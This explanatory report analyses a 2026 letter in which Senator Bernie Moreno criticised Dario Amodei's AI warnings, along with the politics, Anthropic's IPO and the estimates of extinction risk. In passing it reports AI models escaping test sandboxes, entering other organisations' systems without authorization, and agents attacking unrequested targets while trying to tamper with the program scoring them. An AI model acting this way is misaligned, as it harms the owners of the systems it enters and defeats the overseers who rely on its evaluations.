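# Senator Bernie Moreno's October 2026 letter calling Dario Amodei's AI warnings "panic-inducing"

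## Who are Moreno and Amodei, and what led to the letter?

On Monday, October 5, 2026, Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, objecting to how Amodei talks in public about the dangers of AI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’* that the senator accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and of "panic-inducing commentary" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The letter had no legal force, since a senator acting alone cannot compel a company to comply. Moreno was joining a debate that had been going on in Washington for about four weeks, over whether the companies that build the most capable AI models should slow down.

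### The senator and the chief executive

Moreno was born in Colombia, grew up in Florida, and built a group of car dealerships around Cleveland before entering politics. In November 2024, with Donald Trump's endorsement, he defeated Sherrod Brown, the three-term Democratic incumbent, for a seat in the Senate. Senators serve six-year terms, so Moreno was not up for re-election in the November 2026 midterms.

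Amodei trained as a physicist and later led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left with colleagues, including his sister Daniela Amodei, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The company develops Claude, a family of AI models that it sells mainly to businesses, and competes with OpenAI and Google in frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has both sold AI and warned about it from the beginning, because its founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not they took part, and that it would be better if the leading developers included some who worry about safety.

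In January 2026, nine months before Moreno's letter, Amodei published a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning of "real danger" to civilization unless governments and companies acted quickly. In the same essay he distanced himself from AI "doomerism", the belief that catastrophe is close to inevitable. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported his view that such talk had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language, a complaint similar to the one Moreno later made about him.

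### The share sale

Anthropic was still a private company when Moreno wrote. Its shares belonged to its founders, its employees and the funds and large companies that had financed it, and the public could not buy them on a stock exchange. A company first sells shares to the general public in an initial public offering, or IPO. Before an IPO in the United States, the company files a registration form called the S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the securities markets. The form includes a prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and the risks to investors. Companies may submit drafts confidentially and publish the document later, before they begin to market the shares.

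Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June and was reportedly aiming for a listing as early as mid-October (Fortune, 2026). Its draft prospectus leaked in the last days of September. Drawing on a Reuters report about the leak, Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. A week later, Moreno asked how a company could invite Americans to invest while telling them that its product might kill them.

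OpenAI was also preparing to go public, but on September 29 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its IPO until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. Anthropic kept to its own IPO plan.

### September 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and the letter came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. Later that summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,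 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic, announced his resignation. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) attributes his resignation to concern that Anthropic and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

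Other prominent researchers had left AI companies over safety before, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who resigned in May 2024 amid disputes about it. Fortune judged that none of those departures had quite the effect of Coxon's. Within three days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm on Capitol Hill and quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Moreno later quoted both Coxon and a second Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, in his letter.

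Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Saturday, September 12. He uses "pace" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as writing that an "extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Altman backed the call, and so did Elon Musk, whose company xAI also competes with Anthropic. Some lawmakers thought Amodei had asked for too little, and Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

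President Trump, by contrast, called the alarm a "sick conspiracy" on September 14 and rejected any slowdown in a technology race that he wanted the United States to win. His party was not completely united behind him. 李 wrote in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the dispute over AI safety was more than a contest between parties. According to mid-September coverage on the same site, both Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, favored slowing down. Amodei had nonetheless become a convenient opponent, and by the end of the month Basu was describing him as a "MAGA bogeyman", a villain for Trump's political movement.

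### Why the letter says "super intelligence"

Moreno refers to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI", throughout the letter. He took the term from Trump, who had proposed it about two weeks earlier in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc found no other consultation cited in Trump's subsequent order that US agencies use the term.

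Trump signed that executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes the order's purpose as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal departments and agencies must use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

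The order changed the name but not its legal meaning. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that "super intelligence" in the order covers whatever Congress had already defined as AI in Title 15 of the United States Code. That broad definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, which probably covers a bank's credit-scoring program as well as Claude. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose wording for a new legal definition and asked Congress to write the new term into law.

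AI researchers had long used the word "superintelligence" differently. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, although AI companies differ over the exact definition. Sanders had recently proposed legislation to bar "super-intelligent" models, meaning models with powers beyond those of humans. Under the definition in Trump's order, the same phrase would describe nearly every AI system in the country. When Moreno's letter reports Amodei's estimate of the odds that "SI" goes badly, he is using the president's name for AI in general.

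Moreno did not have to adopt the term, because the order applies only to the executive branch. In early December, Giella found that some executive agencies were still writing "AI". Moreno had switched within six days, which aligned him with the president before he had made any argument.

### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also gathered AI industry leaders at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the president's term, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that it refers to AI broadly.

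The commitments fit on a single page, and Mascellino described them in detail. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what those models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. They should also keep their models from breaking into computer systems, a response to the summer's incidents. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and oversee the fixes.

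The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements for now, but its text allows for the measures to become law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, according to Basu. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, dismissed it in a letter to administration officials the following week. According to 李, they cited press reports that Zuckerberg had played a central role in shaping the accord and that Huang had helped win over other companies. They argued that a moral commitment could not replace binding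 rules.

Basu summed up the bargain between Trump and the companies as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The written commitments cover controls and audits, and Mascellino reports nothing in them about how executives should speak. Amodei therefore had not broken the accord by continuing to warn about AI, but Moreno wanted him to show something close to the optimism Basu described.

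Moreno sent his letter six days after the signing. The midterm elections on November 3, which would decide every House seat and about a third of the Senate, were four weeks away. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion for Anthropic, and trading in its shares could begin before the end of October.

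## What did the letter say, and what did it ask Amodei to do?

Moreno's office posted the letter as a PDF on his Senate website, and Axios reported it first. The account below is based on press coverage: Stan's article in The Next Web, which quotes the letter repeatedly, and a summary by 李 that draws on the Axios report.

Moreno complained that Amodei's warnings were frightening the public without helping anyone, and that it was inconsistent for a company to warn people about its product while selling them its shares. He then told Amodei what he would rather hear.

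### The complaints

As evidence that Amodei was alarmist, Moreno cited four statements by three people. Coxon had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, had estimated a greater than 10 percent risk that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Amodei had told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him" and, according to Moreno, had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

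Coxon is an odd person to cite for this charge, because he had resigned wanting AI companies to take the danger more seriously, while Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about it less. The CNN remark connects Coxon to Amodei, because if Amodei mostly agrees with Coxon, Moreno can treat Coxon's alarm as Amodei's own. Nothing Stan quotes connects Amodei to Hubinger's estimate in the same way, and Hubinger was estimating the odds of extinction, a narrower outcome than AI going very badly.

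From these statements Moreno concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". This is a claim about Amodei's character, which goes well beyond accusing him of exaggerating a number. Four statements, two of them by other people, are weak evidence for it. "Instinct" is also a strange word for warnings that Amodei had set out in long essays.

Moreno also wrote that the "panic-inducing commentary" does not tell Americans how the technology can defend them against the threats it describes. This criticism is more modest, and it would hold even if every warning were accurate. Cybersecurity is probably the easiest example. A model that can find flaws in software may help an intruder exploit them, but it may also help the owner repair them first.

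Moreno used the share sale to question Amodei's good faith. He wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest "their hard-earned savings" in Anthropic's development while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". His press release made this criticism its main point. Targeted News Service, which redistributes government press releases, carried the release under the headline "Moreno Blasts Anthropic CEO for Hypocritical Approach to Super Intelligence".

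Moreno accused Amodei of both alarmism and hypocrisy, and the two accusations fit together awkwardly. An alarmist overstates a danger, perhaps sincerely, while a hypocrite may describe it correctly and then act as if it did not exist, so the charge of hypocrisy is most serious if Amodei's warnings are true.

Moreno also objected that focusing on worst-case outcomes crowds out other concerns, and he raised the competition with China. According to 李, he added that dealing with the risks of frontier AI does not mean pausing development or giving up America's technological lead.

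### What Moreno wanted

李 reports that Moreno urged Amodei to say more about how superintelligence can improve Americans' lives, strengthen national security, and counter threats from AI itself. 李 mentions no request that Anthropic postpone its IPO, change how it trains or tests its models, or correct a particular statement.

The argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs roughly like this:

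1. Amodei, along with researchers whose views he largely shares, tells the public that AI may end in catastrophe and possibly in human extinction.
2. These warnings spread panic, and they leave out how AI can protect people from the dangers they describe.
3. Anthropic is about to ask ordinary Americans to put their savings into developing the same technology.
4. A company cannot reasonably ask people to invest in a product while warning them that it may kill them.
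5. Dwelling on the worst outcomes draws attention away from what AI can do for the country, including in its competition with China.
6. The United States can manage the risks of frontier AI without pausing development or giving up its lead.
7. Amodei should therefore talk less about catastrophe and more about better lives, national security and defense against AI threats.

Moreno does not claim in any of these steps that the danger is small. The word "alarmist" implies that it is, but in the press accounts he offers no estimate of his own and no reason to think that 10 or 25 percent is too high. This omission matters because a request to spend more time on the benefits would need a strong defense if there really were a one-in-four chance of disaster.

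Moreno's supporters could answer that people can communicate a real danger badly. For example, a patient could rightly complain about a doctor who accurately gives the odds of dying but never mentions the treatment. This is a fair defense of the second step, but it supports asking Amodei to describe the protections as well as the threats, not asking him to warn less.

The conflict between warning people and selling them shares would end if Amodei stopped warning or Anthropic stopped selling. Moreno asked only that Amodei change what he says, which assumes that Anthropic should keep building and raising money. Someone who agreed with Coxon might accept everything Moreno wrote about savers and still conclude that Anthropic should call off the IPO. OpenAI had done something similar six days earlier, when Altman postponed its share sale on safety grounds. A reader could also reject the fourth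 step outright, arguing that investors are better off when a company tells them the worst.

Moreno accepted that frontier AI carries risks, but said the country can handle them without a pause. Amodei was asking for a slower pace, not a full stop. Their disagreement is therefore about whether safety work can keep up at the present speed, and Amodei thinks it probably cannot. Moreno reportedly ruled out a pause and a loss of the American lead, which leaves open what he would think of a slower pace that kept the United States ahead.

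### A public appeal without legal force

Members of Congress often write to company executives, usually to request information. Senator Bill Cassidy (2025), a Louisiana Republican, sent Anthropic a numbered list of questions about chatbots, with a deadline of October 15, 2025. He first asked whether the company had any tools to verify users' ages before they could use Claude. A company can answer a question like that, and outsiders can judge the answer.

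Moreno's letter seems to have set no deadline and requested no records. 李 lists only its criticisms and the three subjects Moreno wanted Amodei to stress. The same article covers the letter that Democrats Warren and Blumenthal sent to administration officials that week, which set a deadline of October 19 and asked for records of meetings between companies and officials, successive drafts of an executive order on AI testing, and companies' replies to a 31-item questionnaire. Moreno appears to have written alone, since the opening of his press release names no other senator.

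Moreno saw a conflict between Anthropic's IPO and Amodei's warnings, and he asked Amodei for a different tone. Warren had noticed the same conflict, but when she wrote to Amodei three weeks later about the risks Anthropic had disclosed in its IPO documents, she asked for evidence. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that she asked whether the company's safety controls matched its models' abilities and how going public would affect the risks. She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it. She wanted answers by November 3, before the listing.

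The closer parallel to Moreno's letter came from the left, in a letter that Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) sent to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg on August 10. His office labeled it an "AI Pause Letter". Sanders told them that their companies were losing control of their technology, citing a model that had hacked into another company's computers and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He pressed them to treat the danger as a reason to stop, whereas Moreno, writing within two months, pressed Amodei to stop dwelling on it.

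Neither senator could compel Amodei to comply. The Senate gives its committees and subcommittees, not individual senators, the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Defying a committee's subpoena can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress, but ignoring a letter from one senator only risks displeasing that senator, who could respond later with a vote or in a hearing.

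A member of Congress can get a polite reply to a letter but little of the information requested. Representative Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote to Amodei in August about cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, and Amodei responded two weeks later. On September 2 Casar wrote again to say that the response was insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted and had not fully answered most of his questions. One of them was how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorized container, the restricted computing environment meant to hold it.

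A subpoena would not have helped Moreno much, because it can compel documents and testimony but not a more hopeful tone. The First Amendment protects Amodei's right to give his opinion of AI. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that government officials may criticize views they dislike and try to persuade people to drop them, but may not threaten official punishment to suppress them. Nothing in 李's account suggests that Moreno threatened an investigation or a penalty. On that evidence, the letter was lawful persuasion, and Amodei was free to ignore it.

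### Dates, coverage and reply

Moreno sent the letter on Monday, October 5. That date is in the name of the PDF on his website, and both Stan and 李 give it. Stan's article was online by early evening in Washington that day. Some sources imply October 6, probably because the press release says Moreno sent the letter "today" and Targeted News Service distributed it under the date of October 6.

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have replied to Moreno in public, but Amodei had already answered a similar criticism. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that in mid-August he responded on social media to people who blamed his messages about lost jobs and concentrated power for the growing hostility to AI. He conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" and said the best way to counter the criticism was "actually curing cancer"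 and other diseases. Moreno wanted him to talk more about how AI improves people's lives, whereas Amodei's view in August was that the public would be persuaded once AI had improved them.

Anthropic's later conduct suggests the letter changed little. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report of October 26 on the company's IPO filing. Anthropic told investors it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety, and Axios reported the company had no plans to change its behavior. The filing was not a reply to Moreno, but Anthropic had evidently decided to accept political hostility as a consequence of its positions.

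The IPO also went ahead, though not in October, when Moreno had thought it might. A photograph published with BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows Amodei at the opening bell ceremony for the IPO at Nasdaq in New York on November 19. On December 1, Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was again asking the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier AI company, and that the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

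## Which warnings did Moreno target, and did he report them fairly?

Moreno quoted all four statements accurately or almost accurately, but he was less fair in using them as evidence about Amodei. The 25 percent figure was more than a year old, and each speaker had said other things that change how a reader would understand the quotation.

### Coxon: "gambling with our lives"

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of September 8. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reproduces the first post, in which Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Amodei's company, Anthropic, was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

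Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Fortune's headline for Huamani's report placed all three years at Anthropic, but according to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, Coxon joined from OpenAI only in July 2026. He had therefore seen Anthropic from the inside for about two months, and he had not worked on safety there. Moreno treated Coxon as a guide to Amodei's thinking, though he could have cited this limited experience to question how much Coxon knew about the company.

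In the other posts, Coxon criticized AI executives for expressing fear in private while they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", which is nearly the opposite of Moreno's complaint. He also suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which goes well beyond anything Amodei has proposed.

TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported Coxon as saying in the following days that people do not have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. But he also compared the development of AI to the *Terminator* films, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Moreno could have found a more vivid example of alarming language than the phrase he chose.

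The view was Coxon's own, but two current Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", according to a Fortune report that paddo cites. So Moreno had some basis for treating the resignation as a sign of what people at Anthropic believe.

### Hubinger: more than 10 percent

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research into making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. He replied to Coxon within hours, writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at "greater than 10% within the next decade".

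Hubinger says "we" when he calls extinction possible, but "I personally" when he puts its probability at more than 10 percent. Anthropic has never adopted that figure as a company estimate, and Amodei did not give it. Moreno attributed it to Hubinger and kept the words "more than", as did CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The local news site SFist left those words out of its headline.

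Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported two qualifications missing from the press accounts of Moreno's letter. Hubinger considered the current risks low, and in Maxwell's summary the 10 percent applied to a future "without proper safeguards". The second qualification could lower the overall figure. For example, if the chance of extinction is 10 percent without safeguards and close to zero with them, and both futures are equally likely, the overall chance is about 5 percent. But Hubinger's own sentence contains no such condition, so the plainer reading is that he meant more than 10 percent overall.

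Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) shortened this to Anthropic having no plan yet, which is somewhat harsher. Either version should interest a senator more than the percentage, which is one man's opinion about the next ten years. The remark about the plan describes the current state of the company's work, and Hubinger leads part of that work. Moreno could have asked Amodei whether the remark was true.

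### Amodei on CNN

Amodei gave the CNN interview on Sunday, September 13, the day after he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Moreno quoted him as saying he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". In paddo's version, the sentence is "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The two versions mean the same thing, and the difference probably comes from loose transcription.

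Either way, Amodei was disagreeing with Coxon. Paddo thinks the two men agree only on the diagnosis. Both worry about the summer's incidents and that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, but only Coxon was willing to ban further improvement for a time. 李's outlet, Wallstreetcn, headlined its coverage of Amodei's comments that weekend with his view that the risks are real but there is no need to "shut everything down".

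They also differed over who should be in charge. Coxon wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning that a few employees should not decide it among themselves on an office messaging app. In paddo's view, Amodei's plan leaves Anthropic in control of its own pace while outsiders watch. This fairly describes the part Anthropic can carry out alone, but the rest depends on other companies and governments.

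Moreno was therefore right that Amodei shares much of Coxon's fear. But the quotation does not show that he agrees with the phrase "gambling with our lives", which was an accusation against his own company.

### Amodei's 25 percent

Amodei gave this figure at an Axios conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, when asked about the odds of disaster. According to Stan's account of the letter, Moreno set it beside the three remarks from September 2026. Stan does not mention that the figure came from the year before.

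Amodei had given a similar answer even earlier, in a 2023 interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, when he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. He said this combined the risks of a model itself going wrong, people or states misusing it, AI provoking conflict, and society failing to cope. He also noted that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that things would go well. His estimate had stayed in roughly the same range for years, including years in which Anthropic raised money from private investors. Moreno could reasonably object to the estimate, but Amodei had not increased it for the share sale.

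Amodei described the bad outcomes more fully in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Semafor's account of the essay lists AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals creating biological weapons. Amodei (2026) also wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail, which readers would not guess from the 25 percent figure alone.

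Amodei has supplied such figures himself, but in November, after Moreno's letter, he explained why he distrusts them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A doctor might likewise tell a patient that he has a one-in-four chance of a heart attack and add that the odds will fall if he stops smoking. Moreno could fairly reply that Amodei gave a number on a stage, and that people were bound to repeat it without the explanation.

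### Why 25 and 10 percent do not combine

Moreno's letter put Amodei's and Hubinger's percentages close together, which could mislead readers. The two figures don't show that Amodei was more pessimistic than Hubinger, and they can't be added to get a total danger of 35 percent.

Extinction is one of the ways in which AI could go "really, really badly". A permanent dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone would also count as going badly, and so, presumably, would an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, but humanity would survive both. For any one person, over the same period, the probability of extinction therefore cannot be higher than the probability of things going badly:

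P(extinction) ≤ P(going badly)

Adding the two together would count extinction twice. Readers also can't work out Amodei's probability of extinction from his 25 percent figure. The published remarks are consistent with him believing that nearly all of the bad outcomes end in everyone's death, which would put extinction slightly below 25 percent, or that almost none do, which would put it below 1 percent.

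Hubinger was also talking only about the next decade, while Amodei set no deadline. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent over ten years may well put it higher over a century, so Hubinger could be the more pessimistic of the two despite giving the smaller number.

Moreno had better support for linking Amodei to extinction warnings in general. In May 2023 Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it. The statement would have been better evidence than Hubinger's estimate because Amodei signed it himself, though it contains no percentage.

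### What Amodei argued in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was Amodei's most considered statement of his position when Moreno wrote his letter, and it led to the CNN interview. Amodei starts with the benefits of AI, writing that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth, and bring about a revival of democracy and freedom. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

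Amodei had begun with curing diseases, one of the subjects Moreno later asked him to stress. But this does not fully answer the senator, because it is a benefit of AI rather than a defense against AI threats.

Amodei then warns of losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He says commercial competition can make these dangers worse. He gives two reasons why he decided within the last few months that companies must slow down.

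One warning is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, which then helps build the one after. Amodei writes that this has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to break into the program that was scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked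 computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This forecast is frightening, but unlike the 10 and 25 percent figures, it includes a mechanism and a date. If agents have come nowhere near this ability by September 2027, Amodei will have been wrong. Moreno would have had a stronger case for calling Amodei an alarmist if he had given reasons to doubt this prediction.

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

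1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator, and compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
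2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

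The plan depends most on the evaluators, because a promise to slow down means little if no outsider can check whether a company has kept it. Coordination between companies may also break antitrust law if competitors agree to limit what they produce. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. By September 19, 李's outlet was reporting an antitrust suit that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others of slowing the technology together.

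Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause when people first proposed one in 2023. He thought nobody could have used the time well, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He says current models do show coherent action and deception, so researchers can learn from them how alignment goes wrong, and an extra year or two would be worth having. He adds that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

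Amodei's argument depends on safety research producing results quickly once it has the time, not on a particular probability of extinction, such as 10 or 25 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could still accept the argument, since most people would think a 1 percent chance of killing everyone justifies a year's delay. Disproving the figures in Moreno's letter would therefore not refute most of Amodei's case.

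### What the percentages rest on

An insurer can say that a certain kind of driver has a 5 percent chance of an accident in the next year because it has records of millions of such drivers. No comparable records exist of how often superintelligence leads to disaster. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" is how strongly he believes something after weighing arguments about how fast AI will improve, how hard it is to align, and how people will respond.

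Beliefs of this kind can still be better or worse. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's daily probabilities by taking all the days given a 10 percent chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction would happen at most once and nobody would be left to check.

Some researchers try to discipline their judgment by breaking it into parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He listed six things that would all have to happen, from people being able to build such systems to the loss of power amounting to a lasting catastrophe, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. Then he multiplied them:

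0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5 percent. Each factor is still a personal judgment, not a measurement, and small changes add up. Raising the two 40 percent factors to 60 percent brings the result to nearly 12 percent. Carlsmith later revised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. With the factors listed separately, readers can see where they disagree with him, which they couldn't do with a single number.

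The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a harsher conclusion in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argued that a government could justify relying on such a probability if it came from a record of similar past events or from a well-tested theory, like the physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have neither basis, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider them guesses that look precise because they are written as numbers.

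The objection that nobody can justify these figures is better than calling them alarmist, but it applies to an estimate of 0.1 percent as much as to one of 10 percent. The lack of a reliable figure is not evidence of safety.

### What AI researchers say

The largest survey on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers replied, about 15 percent of those invited. Grace and colleagues put three versions of a question about extinction to different groups of respondents, chosen at random:

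| What the respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, caused by humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, with half the respondents above it and half below. The means are much higher because a minority gave very large probabilities. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

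Hubinger's number is therefore fairly common among people who publish AI research, but he applied it to an unusually short period. He gave a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance, over a century, of a broader outcome that also includes humans surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Hubinger was more pessimistic than most of his profession in 2023, perhaps by a wide margin.

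The same survey gives some support to Amodei's habit of discussing great benefits and great dangers together. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Most of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been more interested in the topic or more worried about it. Skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. The answers were also inconsistent. The median probability for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Wording mattered even more for questions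 about timing. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047, but it did not reach 50 percent until 2116 when they asked about the full automation of every occupation. The survey is also three years old, so the respondents had not seen the agents or the incidents that changed Amodei's mind.

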